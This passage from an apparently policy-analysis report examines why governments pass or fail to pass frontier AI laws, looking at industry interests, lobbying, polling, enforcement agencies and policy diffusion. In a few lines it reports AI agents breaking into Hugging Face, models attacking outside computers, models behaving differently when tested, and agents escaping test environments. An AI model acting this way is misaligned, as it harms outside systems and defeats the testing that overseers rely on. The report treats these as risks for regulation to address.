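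The sceptical reply is that these countries lack the means to stop a frontier developer and rely on the United States for their defence. Chips are the only thing they control that could directly limit training in America, and most of the countries that supply chips have not even signed a non-binding appeal. Many of the signatories are members of NATO or, like Australia, have another security treaty with the United States, and they are unlikely to risk that protection while they worry about Russia or China. They would also have to agree on a goal, but the United Arab Emirates wants more computing power built, while Australia's committee wants to license it.

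The sceptics are right about level 4. A coalition that threatened to withhold chips to halt American training would risk its own security and its most valuable exports, and it would also need to restrain China. No government in the group has proposed this.

They are less convincing about audits and incident reports. A coalition could require these with no leverage beyond its members' markets. It could start without American or Chinese consent, but its members would first have to write the duties into their own laws, and most have not. The Australian bill will be an early test of whether a mid-sized country can get evaluators into an American company and how the US government responds.

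## How far do industry interests and voters explain national choices?

Australia plans to impose demanding duties on developers that train their models abroad, while the US Congress has passed no frontier AI law for the developers it could regulate directly. Both choices make sense if governments weigh the benefits of a restriction against its drawbacks at home. This reasoning explains a good deal about which countries have restricted frontier AI. However, it would lead us to expect more laws from small countries than they have passed, and it does not explain why restrictions that most voters support so often fail.

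### A decision rule for a single government

A government restricts frontier AI when the harm it averts by acting, plus the votes it gains, exceeds the revenue, jobs and strategic position it gives up. With H for the harm averted, V for the votes and C for the cost, it acts if:

H + V > C

H includes only the harm that this government's own law would prevent. The leaders of a small country may think AI is extremely dangerous and still expect little from a law, because it would not stop a company in California from training its next model. All three quantities are politicians' guesses, and there is no common unit for lives, jobs and votes. An invented example can still show how they interact:

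| Government (invented) | Harm averted | Votes gained | Cost | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 20 | 0 | 30 | −10 | Abstains |
| Non-host | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.4 | Legislates |
| Host state after public alarm | 20 | 15 | 30 | +5 | Legislates |

The host's law could prevent 40 times as much harm as a non-host's (20 ÷ 0.5), but without the extra votes only the non-host acts. Matching the host's law would take at least 40 non-hosts, and more if their laws prevented some of the same harm. The states most willing to restrict AI may therefore be the ones whose laws prevent the least harm. The extra 15 units of votes change the host's decision, and anything above 10 would have been enough.

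The host also has little reason to count harm to foreigners, who cannot vote there. If its law would avert another 50 units of harm abroad, the world would avoid 70 units at a cost of 30, but the host would still not pass the law unless its own voters rewarded it for doing so.

Whether a host state accepts a law depends on how strict the law is. A duty to disclose might avert only 3 units of harm in the host state but cost it just 1, so the state would accept the duty and still reject a ban. California, a host state, did roughly this when it passed a level 1 law after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill.

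Passing any law also takes up ministers' attention, parliamentary time and staff. If we subtract 1 unit from every country for this, the non-host's gain of 0.4 becomes a loss of 0.6, while the host with 15 units of votes still gains 4. A small country without developers would lose little from a frontier law, but it would also gain so little that even a minor obstacle can stop the law from passing.

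The rule treats each government as if it decided alone. In reality the cost to a host also depends on what its rivals do.

### Where the rule fits and where it fails

| Jurisdiction | Frontier or aspiring developers | Highest level enacted | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Most of the leading ones | None | Yes |
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | 1 | Yes, for a cheap law |
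| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | 3 for public services, none for training | Partly |
| European Union | Mistral | 3 | Yes |
| Illinois | None | 2 | Yes |
| Bloomington, Indiana | None | 3 | Yes |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, owned by an American company | None | Partly |
| Canada | Cohere | None | Partly |
| Japan | Smaller developers | None | Not without counting hopes for an industry |

Bloomington's ban closely fits the idea that industry interests shape these choices. The city has no superintelligence developer to lose, and in practice the ban doesn't affect anyone who might build superintelligence.

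The EU is willing to restrict AI, as the rule predicts, but its law matters more than the rule predicts because a large market can make up for having few developers. The best place for a strict law would be one with many customers and few developers, and very few jurisdictions other than the EU fit that description.

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they worry about unrest, and that worry can influence their choices as votes do elsewhere. This fits China's strict control of public chatbots and its lack of limits on training AI models.

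The many countries that have neither a frontier developer nor a frontier law fit the rule least well. An analyst can make them fit by counting other costs of regulation. Japan and Canada hope for larger AI industries, the Gulf states want data centres, and almost every country has reason to fear American tariffs. These costs are real, but if analysts can add another whenever a country fails to legislate, the rule can never be shown to be wrong. A fair test needs a case where the cost changed and little else did. France comes closest, because it turned against binding rules on models soon after Mistral was founded in Paris.

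### How concentrated the industry is

A few countries bear most of the cost of restricting frontier AI because the industry is concentrated in them. In 2024, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Private investment in AI that year was about $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Private investment understates China's stake, though, because the Chinese state finances much of the industry.

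Computing power is at least as concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity in the AI supercomputers the group could identify, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap in model quality since 2024, so counts of models from that year probably exaggerate the American lead today.

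China's access to chips still depends partly on American officials. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved licences for chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped.

Share prices give an idea of how much the United States could lose from restricting AI. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. This is close to 1% of the world's annual economic output, although market value reflects expected future profits, not output. Many American households own Nvidia shares through pension and index funds. A president who expects a restriction to cause a similar fall, even a temporary one, has a strong reason to oppose it.

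### Lobbying and campaign money

Nvidia also shows how an AI company can influence a government. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

The same case shows the limits of such influence. Huang's return strengthened a push in both parties for tighter chip controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore that faced allegations of helping to supply chips to China. A company that depends on one president's favour can also lose influence when the other party gains power, and Nvidia has since looked for lobbyists with ties to Democrats, who will control Congress from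 January.

Lobbying by AI developers has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that covered all its interests, including social media and privacy. Disclosure reports do not show how much of this spending concerns frontier AI, so they are only a loose measure of pressure on any particular bill.

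Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The group supports one national framework instead of separate state laws, and it chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. A campaign like this can discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI bills even if the target wins.

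Some AI industry money supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. The gift was about a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with.

Some supporters of strict AI laws won seats in Congress despite the spending. Crowell & Moring note that the newly elected members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan who wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause on AI development. But Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, and Wiener ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco, so it is hard to tell from these results how many votes the spending changed.

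In Europe, a company's political contacts can matter as much as its lobbying budget. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, according to documents Time published in 2023. Mistral was far smaller, but its early advisers and shareholders included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. He argued publicly for lighter rules while France was resisting binding duties on models. The French government may have reached the same position without him, because it wanted a national AI champion.

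### What developers gain from asking for rules

Developers want different things from governments, and some ask for regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law, and both have called for federal rules. Their support for regulation could be sincere even if they also benefit from it.

The most respectable benefit to companies is that a law also binds their competitors, so a careful company no longer loses customers to a careless one. Its interest then matches the public's, at least among the companies that the law covers.

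A national law can also replace several state laws and put legal limits on an administration that already restricts models informally. A company that takes part early can help write the law's terms, as Anthropic tried to do with its October draft.

Critics such as Aidan Gomez of Cohere suspect that large companies want rules that small ones cannot afford. The arithmetic supports the suspicion in principle. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year (an invented figure), then:

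- a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it;
- a company with $100 million in revenue pays 5%.

But most of the duties in the California, New York and Illinois state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the second company would avoid most of the cost. The objection applies more strongly to rules without a revenue test, such as the EU's duties for models with systemic risk.

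A company's support for a law means most when the law would burden it heavily. SB 53 required little of Anthropic that it was not already doing. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period before new models can be used to build their successors would burden the company much more, but so far it is only an outline.

When developers support a law, they don't threaten to leave, and the politician who signs it has less to fear from their campaign money. Under the decision rule, this makes laws at levels 1 and 2 easier to pass. It may also make higher levels harder to reach, since legislators can point to a law that the industry accepts and say they have dealt with the problem.

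### What people tell pollsters about AI and regulation

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* and the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) are two of the largest international surveys of attitudes to AI. Stanford HAI reports results from the polling company Ipsos and from the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which surveyed all 50 American states. In January, Ipsos (2026) published a survey it had done for Google.

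| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, Nov. 2024–Jan. 2025 | Over 48,000 people, 47 countries | Does AI need regulation? | 70% yes |
| Pew Research Center, Jan.–June 2025 | 25 countries; 28,333 adults outside the US | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | Medians: 34% concerned, 16% excited, 42% both equally |
| Same survey | Same countries | Trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | Medians: 55% yes, 32% no |
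| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | 23,216 adults, 30 countries | Trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? | Average 54% yes |
| Civic Health and Institutions Project, 2025 | 50 US states | Will federal AI regulation go too far or not far enough? | 41% not far enough, 27% too far |
| Ipsos for Google, published Jan. 2026 | 21 countries | Advance science and medicine through AI, or protect affected industries through regulation? | 58% advance, 41% protect |

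The figure of 70% wanting regulation comes from The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, a summary of the Melbourne study. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 43% considered current regulation adequate. Wanting regulation in general is a weak commitment, however, because "regulation" can mean anything from labels on chatbots to a ban on training. KPMG sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits commercially if people think companies need more of it. The Melbourne survey was conducted online, and online surveys can over-represent young, urban and educated people in poorer countries.

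Google's survey seems to contradict the others, but it asks a different question. Respondents must choose between progress in fields such as medicine and protecting "industries" that AI may affect. Neither answer suits someone who fears a catastrophe, and people who want both cures and safety tests have to pick one. The results are little help to a government in judging whether voters would accept an audit law.

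In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so its figure deserves more caution than Gallup's.

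### Concern was high before the summer of 2026

Polls suggest that Americans were already worried about AI before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. In another Pew survey, covered in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two thirds of 5,119 adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. An AP-NORC poll in September, after the breach, found almost the same share, 64%.

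The questions were not identical, but the similarity suggests that the incidents did more to make AI an urgent issue than to change people's minds about it. Opinion across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) has also been fairly stable since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

Americans care about the race with China, though less than the White House's arguments might suggest. In a separate Pew Research Center survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not very important or not important at all. Three times as many respondents named China as the more advanced country in AI as named the United States. A politician could use that result to argue against restrictions, but most voters do not seem to put winning above everything else.

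### What the midterm exit polls measured

In an exit poll of voters in the November 2026 midterms, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined two issues, so the result is not clear evidence of support for AI laws. A voter angry about electricity prices near a data centre would have given the same answer as one who feared that AI might escape human control.

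CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For most of them, this opposition did not outweigh party loyalty.

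Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of them were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and permit rules. Cato generally opposes such restrictions, but the concentration in Ohio is a good reason not to treat the total as the view of voters nationwide.

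These measures restrict data centres rather than models, so they fall outside the four levels of strictness, though they could still raise the cost of training if enough places adopted them. They also show what it takes for worry about AI to become law, because they have two advantages that frontier AI laws lack. A data centre affects particular neighbours, who know each other and can see what they are trying to stop. A ballot measure lets those neighbours decide directly, without first persuading a committee chair, a party leader and an executive with a veto.

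### Why popular restrictions rarely become law

#### Few people vote on the issue

Politicians respond to opinions that change votes. Political scientists call an issue's importance to voters its salience, and it matters more to a party than the size of the majority. In an invented electorate, suppose that 65% favour a frontier AI law and 20% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a party that backs the law gains and loses:

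- gain: 65% × 2% = 1.3 points
- loss: 20% × 5% = 1.0 points

A 45-point lead in the polls becomes a net gain of 0.3 points at an election. A law could easily lose more votes than it gains if the few opponents included workers who feared for their jobs. Polls that measure only support for a law cannot show this.

An incident can quickly draw public attention to an issue, as the Medicare breach did in Australia. That attention may fade before a legislature acts, which favours governments that can pass a law within months.

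#### Many who want rules distrust the government that would enforce them

Distrust complicates the demand for regulation, especially in the United States. In the Pew survey covered by The Next Web, 67% of Americans did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. Someone who distrusts both may prefer an independent auditor or a flat ban to a law that lets a minister decide case by case.

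Trust in regulation also differs by party. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, even though Democrats in Congress propose most of the strict bills. Democrats could reasonably want a strong law but hesitate to give its emergency powers to Trump's commerce secretary.

Figures on trust depend heavily on the survey. In late March 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew found that 44% trusted their country to regulate it "effectively". If wording and method can produce a 13-point gap within one country, a 5-point difference between two countries in separate surveys is very weak evidence that their levels of trust differ.

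#### Companies have more at stake than any one voter

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with much at stake often beats a large group with more at stake in total. A law might cost five developers $100 million each and be worth $5 a year to each of 200 million adults. Its first-year benefits of $1 billion would be twice its $500 million cost. But each developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon writing to a senator for $5, especially when they could hope that others would do it.

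If the law would prevent a catastrophe, each citizen's real stake is far more than $5. That benefit is still hard for voters to see, because if the law works, the accident never happens. The harm to industry is easier to see, because a company can show a politician the data centre it will cancel.

Olson's argument does not fully explain AI lawmaking. Groups such as ControlAI and Encode now lobby full time for strict laws, often with money from wealthy donors, and former employees of AI companies make persuasive witnesses. Industry is also divided, since Anthropic funds candidates whom other AI investors want to defeat. Organised interests probably explain what laws contain better than how many pass, since California and New York both passed AI laws but dropped their bans on releasing dangerous models.

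### Do public attitudes predict which countries legislate?

Countries with more worried citizens do not have stricter AI laws, which suggests that voters do not decide the matter. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, yet their legislature had already passed a level 1 law. That law was mainly meant to promote the industry, which may be why it could pass without widespread public concern.

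Trust in government explains national choices no better. The table lists Ipsos's figures for 2025, as reported by Stanford HAI, alongside each country's position in early December 2026.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | Highest level of frontier law in force nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | None |
| India | 65% | None |
| Germany | 49% | 3, through the EU |
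| South Korea | 46% | 1 |
| Australia | 46% | None; level 2 planned |
| France | 42% | 3, through the EU |
| Canada | 40% | None |
| Britain | 39% | None |
| Japan | 32% | None |
| United States | 31% | None |

The most and the least trusting countries have no frontier law, and the countries with one are in the middle. People who trust their government may feel less need for a statute, and people who distrust it may doubt that one would work. But Germany and France share one EU law, so the table contains only two separate decisions to legislate, which is far too few to establish a pattern.

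The American states allow a slightly better comparison, because they share a national culture and similar institutions. In the Civic Health and Institutions Project's survey, more people in every state thought federal regulation would not go far enough than thought it would go too far. Nationally, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans thought it would not go far enough. Missouri and Washington had the largest shares with this view, at 48%, but neither has a frontier law. New York, which has one, had one of the largest shares who feared that regulation would go too far, at 31%. Opinion differs less between states than their laws do, so it can hardly explain why only three of them acted.

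A statistical study would face the same shortage of cases. Binding duties on frontier models exist in the EU, China, South Korea and three American states, and researchers would have to separate the effects of industry size, income, public opinion, party control and the number of veto players, among other things. With more possible causes than laws, many different explanations would fit equally well. The American states also copied from one another, so their laws are not independent observations. Counting every law that mentions AI would add cases, but it would include laws on other subjects, such as deepfakes and hiring software.

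Comparing one government with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its institutions and culture barely change. The best examples are France's change of position after Mistral's founding and Australia's after the Medicare breach. Other pressures changed at the same time, so neither case isolates a single cause. But they suggest that a new industry can change a government's position within about a year, and a local incident within a few months.

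## Can governments enforce the limits they pass?

A government that passes a strict AI law still has to enforce it. A rule requiring government approval to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations illustrates the difficulties. No government had such a rule in force by early December 2026, but several had some of the powers needed to enforce one.

| What the state must do | EU | Britain | US federal government | China |
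|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the training run | Developers must notify the Commission | No specific power | No general duty to report | No general duty to report |
| Check its size | Commission can demand records | No specific power | No general power | Only for the planned export licences |
| Test the model | Commission can demand access | With the developer's consent | Mostly with the developer's consent | Compulsory before public launch, mainly for content |
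| Judge the result | Commission | Developer | White House and Commerce Department, case by case | Cyberspace Administration (CAC) |
| Stop the developer | Can take a model off the EU market | No specific power | Export controls | Can refuse a public launch |
| Deal with released copies | Can order a recall | No specific power | No general power | Can make Chinese platforms remove them |

### Finding a training run and measuring it

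A frontier training run is hard to hide completely because it needs so many chips. The number of operations is:

chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it runs them at 40% of that speed. It would reach 10²⁶ operations after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the data centre would need 70 megawatts throughout. The electricity company would notice a customer of that size, but it could not tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a run would reach it in less than six days, and the developer could fit it in between other jobs.

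Governments therefore depend on developers and their employees for information. The European Commission has set up a confidential tool for whistleblowers and can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In the United States, an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

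Checking the size of a run takes more than counting chips. Imagine that the same developer used its 50,000 chips for 90 days and claims to have stayed below 10²⁶. Whether this is true depends on how hard the chips were working:

- at 25% of their top speed: 9.7 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold
- at 40% of their top speed: 1.6 × 10²⁶, well above it

To check whether a developer broke a limit, an inspector would need the computer logs, which may belong to a cloud company instead of the developer. In the EU, a developer that refuses to hand over information or open its model risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety duties, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate.

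### Testing the model and judging the result

Testers can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. Suppose that a model attacks outside computers once in every 1,000 runs. The chance that testers never see it happen is:

- in 500 runs: 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%
- in 3,000 runs: 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A single run can take hours when the model is an agent working on a long task, so 3,000 runs would be expensive. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, and some models do not.

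Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly define what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The AI Office can demand their results, but developers don't have to point out that they made these choices. She proposes a public list of categories that would make the choices visible. This would help officials compare companies, but officials would still need their own risk limit before they could refuse approval.

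In the United States, politics can outweigh the results of government tests on AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The federal testing centre appears to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to heed the centre.

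### Stopping a developer and recalling copies

The Mythos case shows that the American government can stop a model quickly without a frontier AI law. But the restrictions were temporary, and the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff soon pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. Export controls also work poorly for enforcing a limit on training, because they govern who receives a technology, not whether an American company may develop it.

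The government with authority over the data centre can most directly stop a training run. It can order the company to stop and, if necessary, have the electricity cut off. If the data centre were outside the EU, the EU could only threaten to keep the finished model off its market.

A government's control over copies of a model depends on how the developer released it. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy. A two-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up two terabytes, which can be downloaded over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. A recall order would reach the developer and the large hosting sites but not the private copies.

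A government's one remaining option for the largest models is to forbid cloud companies to run them for customers. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which is more than most people own. However, a government cannot recall a model small enough to fit on a laptop.

### How the agencies compare

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Access to models | Technical record |
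|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Over 40, according to the Commission | No separate figure | Compulsory since August 2026 | Formal information requests; no published test of a frontier model |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | More than three times the US centre's | Roughly $80–90 million | Voluntary | Found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their safety reports |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million, plus a loan | Voluntary | Tests unreleased models; stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 |
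| Chinese regulators | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Compulsory before public launch | Tests mainly of content |

The EU figure comes from the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press reports give slightly lower numbers for the unit, with 36 in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 in tportal a few days later. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office, but most had probably not started by August, when a Commission official put the total at only about 145 (Dagens PS, *EU blir världens AI-polis*). In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose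 models by 2030, about four times the present unit.

The AI Office has trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Applicants must be EU citizens, and some take other jobs while they wait months for an answer. The safety unit had no permanent head from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but, according to tportal, had not worked directly on AI safety.

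Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists to advise on risks and testing methods. The AI Office can also ask them to evaluate models. The office moved quickly once it had its powers, sending its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

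The American centre has far less money than AISI. It used to be called CAISI and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at about a sixth. The estimates differ because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan, but they imply similar budgets for AISI:

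- 8 × $10 million = $80 million
- 6 × $15 million = $90 million

CAISI has also lost several leaders. The White House removed one director four days after he started in April, and his successor resigned within months. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The centre still examines unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Transformer reports that many people in Washington rate its technical staff highly. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by AISI and none found by the American centre, though the centre may have found flaws that nobody published.

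China has no single counterpart to AISI or CAISI. The CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the Ministry of Commerce share the work. Chinese regulators can require access to a service before launch, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do, but testing a chatbot's answers would reveal little about whether an agent could break out of a test environment.

### The EU capitals without a supervisory authority

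EU governments had until August 2025 to name national authorities for the AI Act. Politico reported on 9 November 2026 that 16 of the 27 had still not done so officially, according to a translation by mitk.am. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen no authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. The Commission confirmed these numbers. Seven countries had officially named an authority by September 2025 (ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025)), so only four more did so in the next 14 months.

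Missing national authorities matter less for frontier AI. According to Mondaq, the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models itself, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Without a national authority in Austria, hiring software there goes unsupervised, but the Commission can still investigate OpenAI.

The delays show that a government can support a law and still neglect to apply it. Hungary, which has no national body to enforce the law, has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against governments that are behind schedule. In 2025 a group of 31 digital rights organisations blamed the Commission too, saying its failure to respond encouraged governments to hesitate (Biometric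 Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*).

### Does a weak agency make a government less willing to act?

Legislators have good reason to hesitate before giving an agency work it cannot do. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI partly because the standards for applying them were not ready. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI, the American testing centre, needs about $100 million a year, but his own bill provides $20 million. He withdrew an amendment for the larger sum because nobody knew exactly what the centre would need. The lack of expertise in government may also help explain why his FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors.

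Other legislators pass the law anyway and accept that it will be largely symbolic, as Bloomington's council did with its ban on superintelligence. Weak enforcement can discredit stricter rules. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained after the summer's incidents that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

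An expert agency can make a government more willing to act by giving ministers evidence they trust. The clearest example is AISI's letter in November to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who based his warning to Parliament on it. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also his adviser on AI.

The American centre has less chance to persuade anyone because it has stopped publishing, and the government has asked its officials to report informally to the White House. Critics told Associated Press that the administration could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. A White House official said the reason for moving three of the centre's senior staff there was poor coordination with the Commerce Department (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but the public and Congress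 would still not see its results.

A country's ability to enforce an AI law does not decide whether it passes one. Britain has the strongest testing agency but no frontier AI law, while the EU passed its law before it had hired anyone to enforce it. Governments often decide to legislate first and find the money and staff later. A good agency for voluntary testing may weaken the case for a law, because ministers can point out that experts already test the models.

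### Do authoritarian governments enforce better?

Some people expect China to enforce limits on AI better than democracies do, because its officials face no opposition party and little risk of losing in court. Companies' behaviour gives this view some support. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' offensive cyber abilities while the export ban was still a draft, whereas Meta has publicly refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

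But a government has to know about a violation before it can punish anyone, and fear can make violations harder to find. A local official may keep quiet about a company that brings jobs and tax revenue, and an engineer who discovers a secret training run has no free press to tell. China depends on its AI companies to compete with the United States, so it too has a reason to ignore violations.

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a useful test because mining, like training advanced AI, requires many power-hungry machines. University of Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero that July but was back above a fifth by September. They suspected that some miners had never stopped and had only hidden their locations. A frontier training run would be easier to find because it needs thousands of chips working closely together, while miners can spread their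 machines over many small sites.

No authoritarian government has yet tried to limit training, so comparing authoritarian and democratic enforcement remains partly speculative. China would probably stop a training run it knew about faster than the EU could, mainly because Chinese developers are under its jurisdiction. The United States has the same advantage over its own developers, as it showed when it blocked Mythos within days of testing. Democracies may be better at discovering violations, provided they protect whistleblowers and let their testing agencies publish.

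## Does one country's restriction bring others along or move development abroad?

A government that enforces its AI limits perfectly at home can still achieve little if development continues abroad. Its rules can also have more effect than it planned if companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. Political scientists call this copying between governments "policy diffusion", meaning that one jurisdiction's law changes the chance that another adopts a similar one.

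### Four ways a law can spread

In a 2006 article in the journal *International Organization*, Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett described four channels of diffusion. They wanted to explain the spread of free markets and democracy in the late 20th century, but each channel has an example in AI policy:

- Coercion: a powerful state uses threats or rewards to change another state's policy. The United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China.
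- Competition: a government changes its rules to win or keep investment that might go elsewhere. Saudi Arabia's draft law on data centres is an attempt to do this.
- Learning: a government looks at how a policy worked elsewhere. SB 53 had applied in California for six months when Illinois enacted its own law, so officials there could see how developers had responded.
- Emulation: a government copies states it respects, without much evidence that the policy works. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and within about a year Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had similar bodies.

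These channels don't all lead to stricter laws. Competition for investment usually weakens rules, and the United States has used coercion both to spread chip controls and to resist foreign rules on its technology companies. Governments that emulate others can copy an institution without the powers that made the original useful. Governments may also pass similar laws without influencing one another, because an event such as the Hugging Face breach alarms many of them at once.

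### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the world without anyone else's agreement. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules in other markets, and de jure when other governments copy them into law. Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect:

1. The market is too large for companies to give up.
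2. Its regulators are able to enforce the rules.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move, such as sales to local consumers.
5. Companies find it cheaper to make one version for the whole world than to make two.

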